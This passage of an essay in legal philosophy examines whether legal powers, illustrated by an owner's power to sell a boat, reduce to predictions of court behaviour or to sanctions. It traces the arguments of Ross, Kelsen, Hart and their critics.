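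Ross showed that "ownership" cannot simply name the facts, or simply name the consequences, in both rules, because either meaning makes one of the rules empty. If it means having bought the boat, inherited it or acquired it in some other recognised way, then "if she bought the boat, she owns it" becomes "if she bought the boat, she bought it or inherited it or…", which is useless. If it means being able to recover the boat, claim damages and so on, the first rule is informative, but "if she owns the boat, she can recover it" becomes empty. Giving the word a different meaning in each rule makes both informative, but then they no longer share a middle term, so nothing follows from them together. The Swedish jurists Per Olof Ekelöf and Ivar Strahl had moved between these options in the Scandinavian law journals from 1945 to 1950.

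Why keep the word, then? Ross's answer was that it saves a great many rules. Suppose there are three ways to acquire a boat in the harbour: purchase, inheritance and long possession. Suppose each of them has the same four consequences. The person can recover the boat from anyone who keeps it, get damages from anyone who harms it, pledge it for a loan, and sell it. Without the word "owner" the harbour needs a separate rule for each pairing, which makes 3 × 4 = 12. With the word it needs three rules about how someone becomes an owner and four about what an owner can do, which makes 7. For *m* facts and *n* consequences, the number of rules saved is

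***mn* − (*m* + *n*) = (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1.**

With ten facts and twenty consequences, using the word reduces the number of rules from 200 to 30. If there were only one way of acquiring a boat, the word would add a rule instead. The reduction also depends on every fact having every consequence. If people who acquired their boats by long possession couldn't sell them, the harbour's rules would need an exception or a second word.

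Ross thought that whole sentences about ownership have meaning. "She owns the boat" refers to a complicated state of affairs, in which one of the facts that confer ownership has occurred and she can get the boat back, claim damages and so on. He held that proving either half is enough to establish one of the tribe's sentences, because the two always occur together, and he treated ownership the same way. But a successful forger who never bought the boat can recover it from anyone who takes it, as long as the court believes he bought it. He is then the owner by the second half of Ross's test but not by the first. Ross could answer that the second half is about which rules apply to the forger, whatever the court believes. In explaining *tû-tû*, however, he had taken "the rule applies to him" to mean that the tribe will very probably react.

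### What is left without the word

If the middle term can always be removed, then ownership isn't something that exists in addition to the facts and the consequences. The same is true of the power to sell, if "power" is another such word. But the rules connecting purchases with judgments remain, and a rule that the court must award the boat to the buyer is as normative as one that mentions owners. Removing the word leaves open whether that "must" is more than a forecast.

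The power to sell also makes the word harder to remove than the arithmetic suggests. One of Ross's sample rules begins with someone who has *lawfully* acquired a thing by purchase. In the harbour, buying lawfully means buying from the owner (or someone acting for her), so the reasoning still uses the word, but at the beginning instead of the middle. A drafter could replace it there with "someone who built the boat, or bought it from someone who built it, or bought it from someone who bought it from someone who built it", and so on without end. Requiring an unbroken chain of sales going back to the builder would avoid the endless list. Ross is therefore still right that the word can be removed, at least in this simplified harbour. But the replacement describes the boat's history, and two boats that look alike and sit at the same mooring may differ in who can sell them because of something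 that happened forty years ago.

Other critics reject Ross's claim that the word refers to nothing. Brożek, in *On tû-tû*, argues that Ross's reasoning is flawed, and that it would show that almost no word refers to anything. "Fever" connects many causes, such as malaria and influenza, with many effects, such as shivering and thirst. A doctor could write out every connection without using the word, but patients would still have fevers. So a word can refer to something even if people can do without it. Ross also needs to claim that nothing links the sale to the judgment in the way that a raised temperature links malaria to shivering, but what the judge thinks about the sale does link them.

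### Valid law as a forecast of reasons

The judge's thinking is central to Ross's main work, *On Law and Justice* (Danish 1953, English 1958). His example was section 28 of the Danish Bill of Exchange Act, which requires someone who accepts a bill (a written order to pay) to pay it on the due day. Ross held that to call this section valid Danish law is to make a prediction. If someone sues, the court finds that the relevant facts exist, and nothing supporting the prediction has changed in the meantime, then section 28 will be "an integral part of the reasons for the court's decision". Holtermann (2015) quotes the full formula in *This cannot be its meaning in the mouth of the judge*.

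Holmes predicted what courts would do, and Ross also predicted why they would do it. Ross held that judges apply a valid rule because they feel bound by it. MacCormack notes that Ross meant a pure feeling of duty, separate from fear of sanctions or self-interest. An outside observer could notice that judges regularly apply statutes passed in a certain way, but Ross thought only this feeling explained why.

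This lets Ross say that no valid rule gives boats to people who pay bribes, because a corrupt judge doesn't feel any duty to decide for whoever paid. The same holds even if every judge on the coast takes bribes, although then the official rules of sale may not be valid law either, since nobody is applying them. Ross accepted that a statute which courts don't enforce isn't valid law, much as Holmes had said of his unenforceable tax on beer.

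Ross's formula also helps with the forger, because it covers cases in which the court *considers* the facts to exist and so allows for a court that is wrong about them. A judge who believes the forged deed is still applying the rule that only the owner or her agent can transfer the boat. Unlike Frank's theory, Ross's formula lets someone who knows about the forgery say that this rule is valid law, that the forger doesn't satisfy it, and that the judge has made a mistake.

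The weak point in Ross's account is the claim that judges feel bound by the rules they apply. MacCormack objects that a judge may apply a rule with revulsion or with no feeling at all, and that if Ross assumes the feeling must be there anyway, he has invented a fact. Revulsion may not matter much, since a judge can detest a rule and still feel bound by it, but indifference is a more serious problem for Ross because most official work is routine.

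MacCormack also thinks that treating every legal rule as an instruction to judges, as Ross did in *On Law and Justice*, is a gross distortion. Ross later widened his account to include the public's own sense of being bound. The book does deal separately with "norms of competence", the rules that confer powers, when it explains how to verify statements about the law. But if all rules are instructions to judges, the owner's power to sell is just an instruction that, once she has signed, judges must treat the buyer as they would have treated her.

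### Hart's review and the reply for Ross

Hart reviewed the book in "Scandinavian Realism" (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 1959). He was respectful, but he rejected the predictive analysis of validity. He wrote that "this cannot be its meaning" when a judge says that a rule is valid, because she isn't predicting her own or anyone else's behaviour or feelings. She is recognising the rule as one that meets the accepted tests for belonging to the system, and so as a standard for her decision. Cohen had made a similar objection in 1937, but Hart adds an account of what the judge is doing instead.

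Many readers thought this refuted Ross. Holtermann thinks Hart attacked a position Ross never held. Ross wanted to make legal scholarship an empirical science, and he was proposing what a legal scientist *should* mean by "valid", whatever judges or ordinary scholars meant by it. In the Danish text, *gældende* is the scientist's term for a rule that is in force, and *gyldig* is closer to what a judge means when she accepts a rule as correct. The 1958 English translation used "valid" for both and left out the word "scientific" at an important point. On Holtermann's reading, a rule is *gældende* when judges think it is *gyldig*, which is why a scientist can expect them to apply it. In *A Straw Man Revisited*, he also argues that Ross analysed the difference between the internal and external sides of rules more clearly than Hart did.

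The reply answers the charge that Ross misunderstood judges, but it means that his analysis explains less than it was supposed to. On this reading, a scholar who says that the owner has the power to sell her boat is predicting that judges will uphold the sale because they think that the owner has the power to sell it. The prediction still uses the phrase that Ross was supposed to explain, because it needs that phrase to describe what judges think.

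That needn't be a vicious circle. A historian can predict that a seventeenth-century court will hang a woman because the judges think she is a witch, without believing in witches. Holtermann says that Ross took a similar view of judges, who are wrong to think that a legal rule is correct in itself. But the judges at the witch trial were wrong about a definite fact, since the woman had made no pact with the devil, and it is less clear what the judge in the harbour gets wrong. MacCormack finds no evidence that people who talk about their rights believe in imaginary powers. He thinks they would say, if asked, that the law allows them to do certain things. A judge who thinks only that the harbour's rules require her to uphold the sale hasn't made a mistake about anything supernatural, and she may well be right.

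So Ross rejects powers as invisible things and locates what remains of them in the minds of officials, which means he no longer reduces them to official behaviour and force. Judges in two harbours might uphold the same sales and send out the same bailiffs, the first group because they think the rules require it and the second because a gang of boat dealers has threatened their families. Holmes's bad man would get the same advice in both places, but on Ross's theory only the first harbour has valid rules of sale. A reductionist can reply that the judges differ in what they *would* do, since the frightened ones would stop upholding those sales if the gang left town, although the two harbours' court records may be identical until then.

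## Whether powers can be rebuilt out of sanctions: Kelsen's attempt and Hart's reply (1945 to the present)

A rule that lets an owner sell her boat doesn't look much like a threat. Sanction theorists think every law threatens, orders or regulates a penalty, so they have to connect this rule to a penalty too. Some of them say the penalty is nullity, meaning that the sale is void if the owner gets the paperwork wrong. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen said instead that the rule is only a piece of a law, and that the complete law tells officials when to use force.

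Even if one of these ideas works, it achieves only half of the reduction. It turns the owner's power into rules about the force that officials *ought* to use. Somebody who thinks powers are predicted enforcement still has to reduce that "ought" to a prediction of the force officials will use, a step Kelsen refused to take.

### Nullity as a penalty

Suppose the harbour's law requires a seller to sign a deed in front of two witnesses. If an owner sells her boat on a handshake, the sale is void. Austin had already counted such nullity as a sanction. On his view, the rule orders sellers to find witnesses, much as the criminal law orders people not to steal, and sellers who disobey lose their sale.

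Hart gave several replies in *The Variety of Laws*, the third chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961; pages 33 to 35 of the later editions). The first, which he thought minor, was that nullity often does no harm to the person who failed to meet the condition. A boy who regrets agreeing to buy a boat will be glad to learn that he was too young to bind himself. Kanowitz (1966), in *The Place of Sanctions in Professor H.L.A. Hart's Concept of Law*, answered that Hart had considered the wrong person, because lawmakers aim the age rule at adults who might take advantage of boys, and the adult does lose his bargain. Kanowitz seems to be right.

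Hart next replied that nullity and punishment have different purposes. Lawmakers punish theft to reduce it, but their aim in voiding informal promises isn't to stop people from making them. It would be odder still to say that a parliament punishes its members when their bill fails to get a majority. A footballer who misses the goal doesn't score, but nobody thinks the referee has punished him. Kramer accepts these examples but thinks Hart overstated the point. Lawmakers void contracts with children and people of unsound mind partly to deter others from exploiting them, and in those cases nullity works much like a penalty. So Hart's reply shows only that nullity isn't always a penalty.

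The most damaging reply is that a rule about how to exercise a power cannot exist without its supposed penalty, invalidity. Without the punishment for theft, there would still be a rule against stealing to follow or break, but if unwitnessed deeds also transferred boats, nothing would remain of the rule that a sale needs witnesses. Kanowitz objects that the rule's obvious purpose, making fraud harder, is enough to make it intelligible. A legislature could uphold unwitnessed sales and fine the sellers, but it would then have created a duty to call witnesses, and an owner who ignored that duty would still have sold her boat.

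Kramer also thinks this is Hart's stronger argument. A rule that conferred a power without setting any conditions would be empty, and if it sets conditions, failing to meet them makes the attempt void. In a harbour where nothing could make a sale void, a thief's deed would transfer a boat just as the owner's would. Treating nullity as a penalty is therefore a mistake about what these rules are, not just an unhelpful way of describing them.

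### Striking down an order and ignoring it

Hart also wrote as though rules of this kind simply help people do what they want. Stith (2008), in *Punishment, Invalidation, and Nonvalidation*, argues that nullity can be a very effective way of controlling power-holders. He imagines a captain with full legal power over a sergeant, who has full legal power over a private. The captain wants to stop tomorrow's hike because the private seems exhausted.

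The captain can forbid the sergeant to order the hike and threaten to punish him if he does. If the sergeant orders it anyway, the order is still binding. A private who refuses has broken a duty, so the sergeant punishes the private and the captain punishes the sergeant. The captain can instead take away the sergeant's power to order this hike. Then the order is void, the private need not go, and neither has done anything punishable.

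Stith thinks taking away the power restricts the sergeant more. A sergeant who faces punishment can still choose to accept it, just as Adam and Eve could still eat the fruit. Taking away his power is like putting a force field around the tree. Stith's real example is *Van Gend en Loos*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1963. The Netherlands had reclassified a product, raising its import duty in breach of the European treaty. The treaty already had procedures for dealing with states that broke it, but the Court went further and in effect told the importer that he needn't pay. Until then a Dutch government could have raised the duty and faced the consequences, but now its attempt to do so had no legal effect.

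This is awkward for anyone who thinks of nullity as a penalty, because a person can usually choose to disobey and accept the penalty, and the sergeant has no such choice. But the force field only stops him from creating a duty. He can still shout at the private at five in the morning, and a private who doesn't know that the order is void will probably go on the hike. Stith himself says that the method needs a private who knows he can refuse and a captain who would step in if the sergeant punished him for refusing. Threatening the sergeant with severe punishment might prevent more hikes than voiding his orders.

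Stith also distinguishes invalidation, which is striking down an act, from nonvalidation, which is merely not recognising it. Suppose two parents tell their child to be in bed by nine. The state might take no notice, leaving the child with the same duty at home as before. It might punish the parents for setting such an early bedtime, although the child could still feel bound by it. Or it might declare the bedtime void and tell the child she has a right to stay up. Stith thinks each response restricts the parents more than the one before. In his view, Hart made nullity look harmless because he didn't separate invalidation from nonvalidation. He takes Hart's early examples, such as informal promises, to be cases where the courts take no notice, whereas constitutional limits on a legislature exist to invalidate its acts.

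An oral sale is harder to classify than an informal promise, because courts can leave the promise alone but can't stay neutral about who owns property. In one of Kanowitz's examples, a seller orally agrees to sell land and then backs out. The law requires such agreements to be in writing, so the court won't help the buyer. If he moves onto the land anyway, the court will have him removed and perhaps imprisoned. Refusing to recognise his purchase therefore means using force to protect the seller. Austin's followers would say that the buyer is being penalised for not getting the agreement in writing. Kelsen, as Kanowitz explains, would say only that the conditions for using force on the buyer's behalf haven't occurred, and that the conditions for using it against him have.

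### The boat rule in Kelsen's form

Kelsen's *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) described law as "an organization of force" that lays down who may use force against whom, and under what conditions. In this theory, saying that conduct is legally forbidden means that it is the condition of a sanction. Kelsen thought that a rule such as "do not steal" adds nothing to the rule directing officials to punish thieves. He counted everything else in the law, including the constitution, among the conditions for sanctions. *Hans Kelsen's Allgemeine Theorie der Normen and Power-Conferring Norms* (Tusseau 2021) quotes an example from 1932: if an elected parliament votes that thieves must be punished, the monarch assents, the official bulletin publishes the law, and someone steals, then he ought to be punished.

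The rule on selling boats goes into this form in a few steps.

1. Start with the rule as a lawyer would state it. *An owner can sell her boat by signing a deed before two witnesses.*
2. Ask who acquires a duty when she does so. *If the owner has signed a deed before two witnesses, anyone who has the boat must hand it to the buyer on request.*
3. Replace the duty with the force behind it. *If the owner has signed a deed before two witnesses, and someone who has the boat refuses to hand it to the buyer, and the buyer sues, then the court ought to have the boat taken from him by force.*
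4. Add the rules that made the statute and the judge. *If the assembly passed the sales law as the constitution requires, and the owner has signed a deed before two witnesses, and someone who has the boat refuses to hand it to the buyer, and the buyer sues before a judge appointed as the constitution requires, then that judge ought to have the boat taken from him by force.*

The owner's power to sell has become a few words in an if-clause. The same words will turn up in many other laws, such as the one that tells the sheriff when to seize the boat for the buyer's debts. (The word "owner" needs replacing too, as it did for Ross.)

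The result looks much like the condition drawn from Corbin, under which a person has a power if her act changes what officials would do. Kelsen's version uses "ought" instead of "would", which helps with several of the earlier problems. The forger doesn't meet the conditions for a sale, even if the judge believes his deed. A judge who takes a bribe and gives the boat to a stranger has done what she ought not to do. The owner's power is also no weaker when the sheriff is bad at finding boats. In Kelsen's own example, a thief escapes and the judge can't punish him, but the rule that thieves ought to be punished is still valid.

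But these advantages come from giving up on prediction. Kelsen criticised Austin for treating an order as binding whenever the person who gives it can enforce it. A bandit can force someone to hand over cash, but his order still isn't binding. An official's order is binding because a rule has authorised him to give it, even if he has no actual power over the person he orders. Kelsen did keep one connection with the facts, because he held that a rule is valid only if it belongs to a legal order that people generally follow. So the owner needs a harbour whose legal system works on the whole, even if no sheriff will find her boat. Kelsen added that a single rule can also lapse if officials and citizens ignore it for long enough.

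### What the translation leaves out

Hart called Kelsen's theory "formidable and interesting" (page 37). He also discussed a milder version, which Kramer attributes to Bentham and which stops at the second step above. In that version, laws that impose duties on citizens are already complete, and only the rules that confer powers become if-clauses. Hart thought both versions achieved uniformity by distorting what the rules are for.

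Most people learn that stealing is illegal and apply the rule to themselves. Courts matter when this fails, but Kelsen's form presents the failure as the law's main business. Hart grants on page 40 that Holmes's bad man may learn all he wants to know from this form. But he asks why the law should be less concerned with the "puzzled man", who would do what is required if he were told what it was, or with the man who wants to arrange his affairs. The boat owner wants to arrange hers, and she hopes that neither she nor her buyer will ever meet a judge. Her power makes her, in Hart's phrase, a "private legislator" (page 41).

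Hart compared Kelsen to someone who claims that all the rules of baseball are really instructions to the umpire and the scorer. On this view, the rule about runs is just an instruction to the scorer to record them. The comparison is good, but it also shows the limits of Hart's objection. A complete set of instructions to the scorer would give the right score for every game, although it would be a strange way to explain why the batter is running. Likewise, Kelsen's form could give the right answer about who should get the boat in every case. Kramer notes that Hart objected to what the restatement obscures, not to its logic. The objection therefore counts against the claim that Kelsen's form captures what people *mean* when they say that an owner can sell her boat, but it doesn't refute the claim that her power consists in the conditions for using force.

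Kanowitz doubts that people see these rules in the way Hart describes. He thinks many regard the formalities of marriages, contracts and wills as obstacles, and comply because they fear the state won't recognise what they have done. He also says that the law only recognises powers people already have. He imagines a cave-dweller who helps his neighbour move a heavy rock in return for the same help the next day. When the neighbour breaks his promise, the helper can still go into the neighbour's cave and take five gourds. But this is only physical ability, since a strong man can also take five gourds from someone who promised him nothing.

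Hart's remark on page 39 causes Kelsen more trouble. Unlike Holmes's bad man, Hart distinguishes a fine from an equal tax, because only the fine implies that someone has done wrong. Kelsen needs this distinction too, but he defines wrongdoing as the condition of a sanction, and his laws have many conditions. Suppose the owner sells her boat and then refuses to hand it over, so the court has it taken from her. Her signature and her refusal were both conditions of the force used against her, and she could have avoided it by omitting either one, but only the refusal was wrong.

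To explain why a sale isn't an offence, Kelsen has to mark one of the conditions for using force as the unlawful one. In a passage that Tusseau quotes, he describes the use of force as "qualified as the consequence of an unlawful act". But neither the list of conditions nor the force itself shows which condition is unlawful. Corbin had the opposite problem, because he had to count an assault as the exercise of a legal power. Here the translation goes wrong by Kelsen's own standards, since it loses a distinction that every lawyer needs.

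Neil MacCormick tried a simpler way of turning powers into duties. He said that the rule that lets people make promises imposes an obligation that depends on their saying the right words. Kramer answers that somebody who will have an obligation *if* she promises doesn't have one yet. She has a liability in Hohfeld's sense, which one would expect to find alongside a power. Exercising a power can also create something other than an obligation. For example, an owner who appoints an agent to sell her boat gives him a power.

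### Who punishes the last official?

Kelsen's theory also had a difficulty that led him, over several decades, to reverse the relation between duties and powers. The form above says that the judge *ought* to have the boat taken, which sounds as if she has a duty. But Kelsen held that a person has a legal duty only if some official ought to apply a sanction when she fails to do it. So there must be a second official who ought to punish the judge if she does nothing, a third who ought to punish the second, and so on:

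- If the thief keeps the boat, official 1 ought to take it.
- If official 1 doesn't, official 2 ought to punish official 1.
- If official 2 doesn't, official 3 ought to punish official 2.

A harbour has a limited number of officials. If the last is official *n*, no official *n* + 1 can punish him, so by Kelsen's definition he has no duty to punish anyone. A general rule that every official must answer to some other official, in a circle if necessary, might close this gap, but Hart points out that in many legal systems an official who ignores directions to punish isn't punishable.

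Kelsen considered the objection that every sanction would need another behind it, without end. According to Tusseau, he answered that a rule is a legal rule because it *provides for* a sanction, whether or not another sanction stands behind it. Tusseau replies that this addresses a worry about whether rules will be effective, but the problem comes from Kelsen's definition of a duty. In a note in a later book, Kelsen also conceded that the series must end with a rule that empowers an official to apply a sanction but doesn't require him to.

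With this change, the thief's duty to hand over the boat consists in some official's legal power to take it from him if he doesn't. Paulson argues in *Hans Kelsen as Outliner* that Kelsen's early theory tried to get rid of commands but kept the ones addressed to officials. In the 1930s Kelsen made empowerment basic and derived obligation from it. *Empowerment* (Paulson 2019) dates this shift to the mid-1930s, when Kelsen recast the rule about sanctions as a rule that empowers officials.

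Kelsen took much longer to extend the idea to people like the boat owner. Tusseau shows that Kelsen kept treating the rules for making statutes and contracts as fragments. In 1960 Kelsen widened the word "ought" to cover commands, permissions and authorisations. Tusseau objects that nobody can then tell which of these a rule expresses without checking whether another rule punishes the official who ignores it. He also sees no reason why rules that confer powers should still count as fragments after this change.

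One passage in Kelsen's posthumous *General Theory of Norms* still reduces empowering to commanding, but elsewhere the book treats empowering as a separate function of norms, alongside commanding, permitting and repealing. Tusseau credits this separate treatment to Adolf Merkl, a friend and follower of Kelsen's, who described how people make law in stages, from the constitution down to the individual judgment. At each stage somebody has to make a decision that doesn't follow logically from the stage above. A judge has to order that this boat be given to this buyer, because the sales law doesn't itself produce that order. Only a rule that confers a power can settle whose order counts.

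Even on the view Kelsen held from the 1930s, part of the original project survives, because the owner's power to sell could be just a condition of a judge's power to use force. Private powers would then reduce to official ones. But official powers are legal powers too, and the reduction was supposed to explain them as well. To complete it, someone would have to say that the last official's power is only his physical ability to take the boat without anyone stopping him. Kelsen couldn't say this, because the bandit has the same ability.

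Kelsen answered that lawyers presuppose a "basic norm", which requires people to behave as the makers of the first constitution laid down. He wrote that its whole function is to confer the power to make law. He also allowed that the first constitution might come from a usurper. If rebels take over the harbour and people generally obey them, lawyers will presuppose a new basic norm and treat the rebels' orders as law, but if the rebels fail, the same acts are treason.

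A reductionist will say that in this case effective control alone explains why the rules are valid, and that the presupposition is only a more respectable name for it. Kelsen replied that control is a condition of the rules' validity but not the reason for it. He thought that without the presupposition, nobody could interpret anything the rebels did as making law.

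## Hart's internal point of view against prediction (1961 to the present)

Kelsen held that effective control counts as law only for people who presuppose a basic norm. Hart also thought that control was not enough, but he added an attitude that the people in the harbour either have or lack, which he called the internal point of view. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) explained it with a traffic light. Someone who watches a busy street long enough learns that the cars will probably stop when the light turns red. He can treat the light as a sign of this, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. They take the internal point of view because they accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and everyone else's.

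Accepting a rule doesn't require approving of it. Scott Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) breaks acceptance down into things people do. Someone who accepts a rule intends to follow it, uses words like "ought" and "wrong" to criticise people who break it, and doesn't object when others criticise them. She may have any reason for this. Hart's examples were long-term self-interest, concern for others, unthinking tradition and the wish to do as others do. He added that people may accept a rule they realise is morally objectionable. In Shapiro's example, a judge might apply the law just to collect her pay. Hart's account therefore avoids the trouble Ross had with judges who feel nothing. A bored clerk accepts the rule on deeds if he follows it and would correct a colleague who got it wrong.

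### Four ways of looking at the same sale

Hart called every other standpoint "external", which groups together some very different people. Shapiro sorts them with a grid, first separating people who have to decide how to act under the rules from people who only want to describe what goes on. He then divides the first group by whether they accept the rules, and the second by whether they report what people think about the rules or record only what people do. Here is the grid applied to the stolen boat, just after its owner has signed the deed of sale.

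| Standpoint | Aim | What this person might say |
|---|---|---|
| Participant who accepts the rules | To decide how to act | "The boat is the buyer's now, so the thief must give it to him." |
| Bad man | To decide how to act | "If I keep this boat, the sheriff will probably come for it." |
| Observer who reports attitudes | To describe | "People here treat a signed deed as making the buyer the owner." |
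| Observer who records only behaviour | To describe | "After someone marks a paper like that, men in uniform sometimes move a boat." |

Only the first is internal in Hart's sense. As a theorist he took the third standpoint, because he described other people's acceptance of rules without needing to share it. He thought the fourth observer could predict people's reactions fairly well and live among them without trouble, but could not describe their life in terms of rules, and therefore could not describe it in terms of duties or powers.

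Zipursky (2006) reports in *The Internal Point of View in Law and Ethics* that the legal economist Robert Cooter uses the economists' distinction between preferences and constraints to separate the participant from the bad man. Suppose someone finds a drifting boat worth $1,000 to him and has a one in ten chance of a $5,000 fine if he keeps it. The fine costs him $500 on average, so a bad man keeps the boat. Someone who would also give up $600 to obey the rule returns it. The fine is the same constraint on both men, but only the second has a preference for obeying.

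The forger is a bad man on this grid, but his plan depends on a clerk who is not, because forging a deed would be pointless if the clerk entered the name of whoever frightened him most.

Perry takes "internal" to mean "insider's", so he reads Hart as asking legal theorists to consider how the law looks to at least some of its participants. Shapiro, who had already disputed this reading in *The Bad Man and the Internal Point of View* (2000), objects that Holmes did consider a participant's view. Holmes's bad man lives under the law and has to decide what to do about it, so he is as much an insider as anyone. If Hart had wanted only an insider's view, he would have had no complaint against Holmes. Hart objected that Holmes left out the insiders who accept the rules.

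Shapiro seems right about what Hart meant, but then Hart needs a reason for giving a special place to insiders who accept the rules. Hart thought such people are normally the majority, which may be false of a particular harbour. Shapiro finds a better reason in Hart's theory. A society could consist entirely of people who accept its legal rules, but not entirely of bad men, because a legal system needs officials who accept a common test of what counts as law.

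### The rule of recognition

Hart arrived at this test by imagining a society whose rules say only what people must and must not do. If its members disagreed about the rules, they would have no way to settle the matter. They couldn't change a rule on purpose, and nobody could give a final ruling on whether someone had broken one. In the extreme case, no one could release another person from a duty or transfer the benefit of it. Other people would have to keep off the owner's boat, but she couldn't make it anyone else's.

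Such a society lacks rules about rules, of which Hart described three kinds. Rules of adjudication let certain people decide whether someone has broken a rule. Rules of change let people make and repeal rules, and let private people make wills and contracts and transfer property. The rule of recognition settles which other rules belong to the system.

*The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart's next chapter, traces a by-law of the Oxfordshire County Council back to this last rule. The by-law is valid because a minister's order authorised it, the order because a statute authorised the minister, and the statute because English courts treat whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts as law. No further rule makes this rule about Parliament valid. Kelsen would have said that lawyers presuppose its validity. Hart compared this to saying that we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre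 bar in Paris is correct. People can check only whether officials actually use the rule, which is a question of fact that an outside observer can answer.

An ordinary rule doesn't need a practice of its own. As Shapiro points out, jaywalking can be illegal in a town where everyone does it, because the rule against it passes a test that officials accept. Similarly, a harbour statute can give owners a power to sell by public declaration even if no owner has ever done so.

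Kramer, in *In Defense of Hart*, adds that the rule of recognition confers powers as well as duties. It requires officials to treat certain rules as law and makes their findings on the matter binding on others. Without that power, a judge could have an opinion about the sales law, but she couldn't settle anything between the buyer and the thief.

### Applying a rule is not forecasting a penalty

Hart began his case against prediction with the example of a robbery. If a gunman orders a man to hand over his money, and he does, we say that he *was obliged* to hand it over, but not that he *had an obligation* to. Saying he was obliged is mostly a statement about his fears and motives. An obligation would need a rule, and someone could have one without being afraid. Austin had seen that the person's own fears don't matter, so he defined obligation by the actual chance of suffering for disobedience.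 Hart gave two objections to this definition.

The simpler objection is that an obligation can remain when there is no chance of punishment. It makes sense to say that a man has a duty to report for military service even if he has fled the country or bribed the police and will certainly never be punished. The same is true of powers, since a deed can be void even if no court will ever find out. A reductionist can account for flight by counting what officials *would* do if they caught the man, but this doesn't work for the bribe, because the bribed police would do nothing even if they found him.

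Hart thought the other objection was the fundamental one. Breaking a rule makes a hostile reaction likely, but people who accept the rule also treat the breach as a reason for reacting. If a court orders the thief to give up the boat and explains that its owner sold it to the buyer, it offers him a reason. If the court explains only that it was likely to make him give up the boat, it offers him no reason, though on the predictive theory the two explanations mean much the same thing.

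Hart conceded that people who apply rules usually take some predictions for granted. A cricketer who says "he's out" assumes that the umpire and the scorer will probably act as usual, but he isn't asserting that they will. Discussing who can sell what under a legal system that nobody follows is likewise usually pointless, but it still has a meaning. Teachers of Roman law solve problems as if the system were still in force, and Hart mentions the Russian exile who still claims property under the Tsar's laws of inheritance.

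This is a strong argument against the claim that statements about powers *mean* forecasts. It is weaker against the claim that powers consist in facts about officials. Someone who says "She can sell the boat" may be applying a rule, but the existence of that rule may still consist in what officials do and think. Hart himself said something similar about the rule of recognition.

### The judge who would have to predict herself

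According to Hart, a judge who says that a rule is valid is giving part of the reason for her decision, not predicting it. Cohen had made a similar point in 1937. If a judge treated the validity of the owner's deed as a forecast of her own ruling, the forecast would be right whichever way she ruled, so it would not help her decide. She needs some other ground, such as whether two witnesses signed, and lawyers ordinarily regard that ground as what makes the deed valid.

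Sometimes a judge does have good evidence about her own future conduct. Suppose she has taken a bribe from the forger to uphold his deed, and knows that she always keeps such bargains. She can confidently predict that she will uphold the deed while knowing that it is void.

Luban replies on Holmes's behalf that judges predict what later judges will do. This only moves the difficulty up to the appeal court, where the judges face the same question about whether the deed is valid. Courts can't all answer it by predicting what the next court will say.

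Hart allowed that prediction is often the best lawyers and their clients can do. Where a rule is vague, a careful lawyer can only guess how the court will rule. But in his seventh chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he compared many predictions of court decisions to predicting that chess players will move the bishop diagonally. Anyone can make that prediction, and it comes true because the players accept a rule about bishops that isn't itself a prediction.

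A reductionist can accept all this about judges and lawyers and keep his theory for outside observers, as Ross did on Holtermann's reading. But the observer then has to know what the judge accepts.

### A final decision can still be mistaken

The highest court has the last word, and a critic who says it got the law wrong changes nobody's legal position. Some lawyers have concluded that the law is whatever the courts say it is, an idea Hart tested on a game.

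At first the players keep score themselves. They apply the scoring rule and mostly agree, but now and then they have an argument that nobody can settle. So they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. From then on, what a player says about the score has no effect on the result, but he is still applying the scoring rule as well as he can, and so is the scorer. If they disagree, the scorer's ruling stands, but the player's statement was still an application of the rule, not a failed forecast of the ruling.

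Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to record. The players could only guess what he would say, and he could never make a mistake. A cricket scorer can make one, for example if he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved. The harbour's highest court can likewise record a sale when the owner never signed, and the forger then keeps the boat. Frank's theory could account for that decision being final, but not for its being wrong.

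Hart's account also covers forgeries that nobody ever discovers. Officials in the harbour accept a rule that only the owner, or someone acting for her, can transfer a boat. Neither the owner nor anyone acting for her signed the deed, so it is void under that rule, even if every official always believes it is valid.

A game can survive some mistakes, but if the scorer ignores the scoring rule most of the time and the players put up with it, they are no longer playing cricket. Something similar would be true of a harbour in which every judge sold verdicts. Under Llewellyn's test, a banknote folded inside the deed was a legal requirement if clerks regularly insisted on one. Hart's test is narrower. It treats the practice as a rule if the clerks openly demand the banknote and scold a colleague who lets a deed through without one, but as only a shared habit if each of them pockets the money in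 secret and would be ashamed to have it known.

Courts have more freedom than scorers because rules are vague in borderline cases and a court's ruling can bind later courts. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that on this account Hart never denied that judges have discretion, only that it amounts to scorer's discretion. A bad ruling from the highest court may therefore become law for later cases and still have been a mistake when the court made it.

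### Who counts as the harbour office?

Hart's remaining argument is that officials depend on law for their status. In *Persistent Questions*, the book's opening chapter, he imagines an ordinary reader protesting that law can't just be what officials or courts do, "since it takes a law to make an official or a court". In the later chapter on rule-scepticism, he adds that the people who sit on a court change over time, and that only a rule conferring jurisdiction on them gives their decisions authority. Jurisdiction is a legal power, so explaining legal powers by predicting what courts will do already assumes one.

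Suppose an impostor sets up a desk on the quay with a rubber stamp and a register, while the real clerk is still at work. The owner signs her deed, and her lawyer forecasts that the harbour office will enter the buyer's name. Anyone checking that forecast has to look in the correct register. Both men stamp papers and write in registers, but the harbour board appointed only the real clerk, under a statute that lets it appoint clerks. The forecast about the owner's power to sell therefore depends on the board's power to appoint and the clerk's power to register.

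A reductionist might identify the real clerk by watching whom people obey, but this test may also pick out a gangster, as Llewellyn's definition of authority showed. The test also works poorly for a new clerk. Nobody is yet in the habit of obeying her on her first morning, but her first entry counts as much as her hundredth. The reductionist can answer that people are disposed to go along with anyone the board names. This is probably true, but he then has to explain how to identify the board.

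A defender of the prediction theory might claim only that *private* powers are forecasts, and exempt the rules that set up courts. Hart thought some of the realists may never have meant more than this. He added that this narrower claim wouldn't be enough for those who called statutes mere "sources" of law, because the legislature that makes a statute also needs a rule that gives it power. The narrower claim has the same problem as Kelsen's later theory, in which an owner's power depends on official powers that the theory leaves unexplained.

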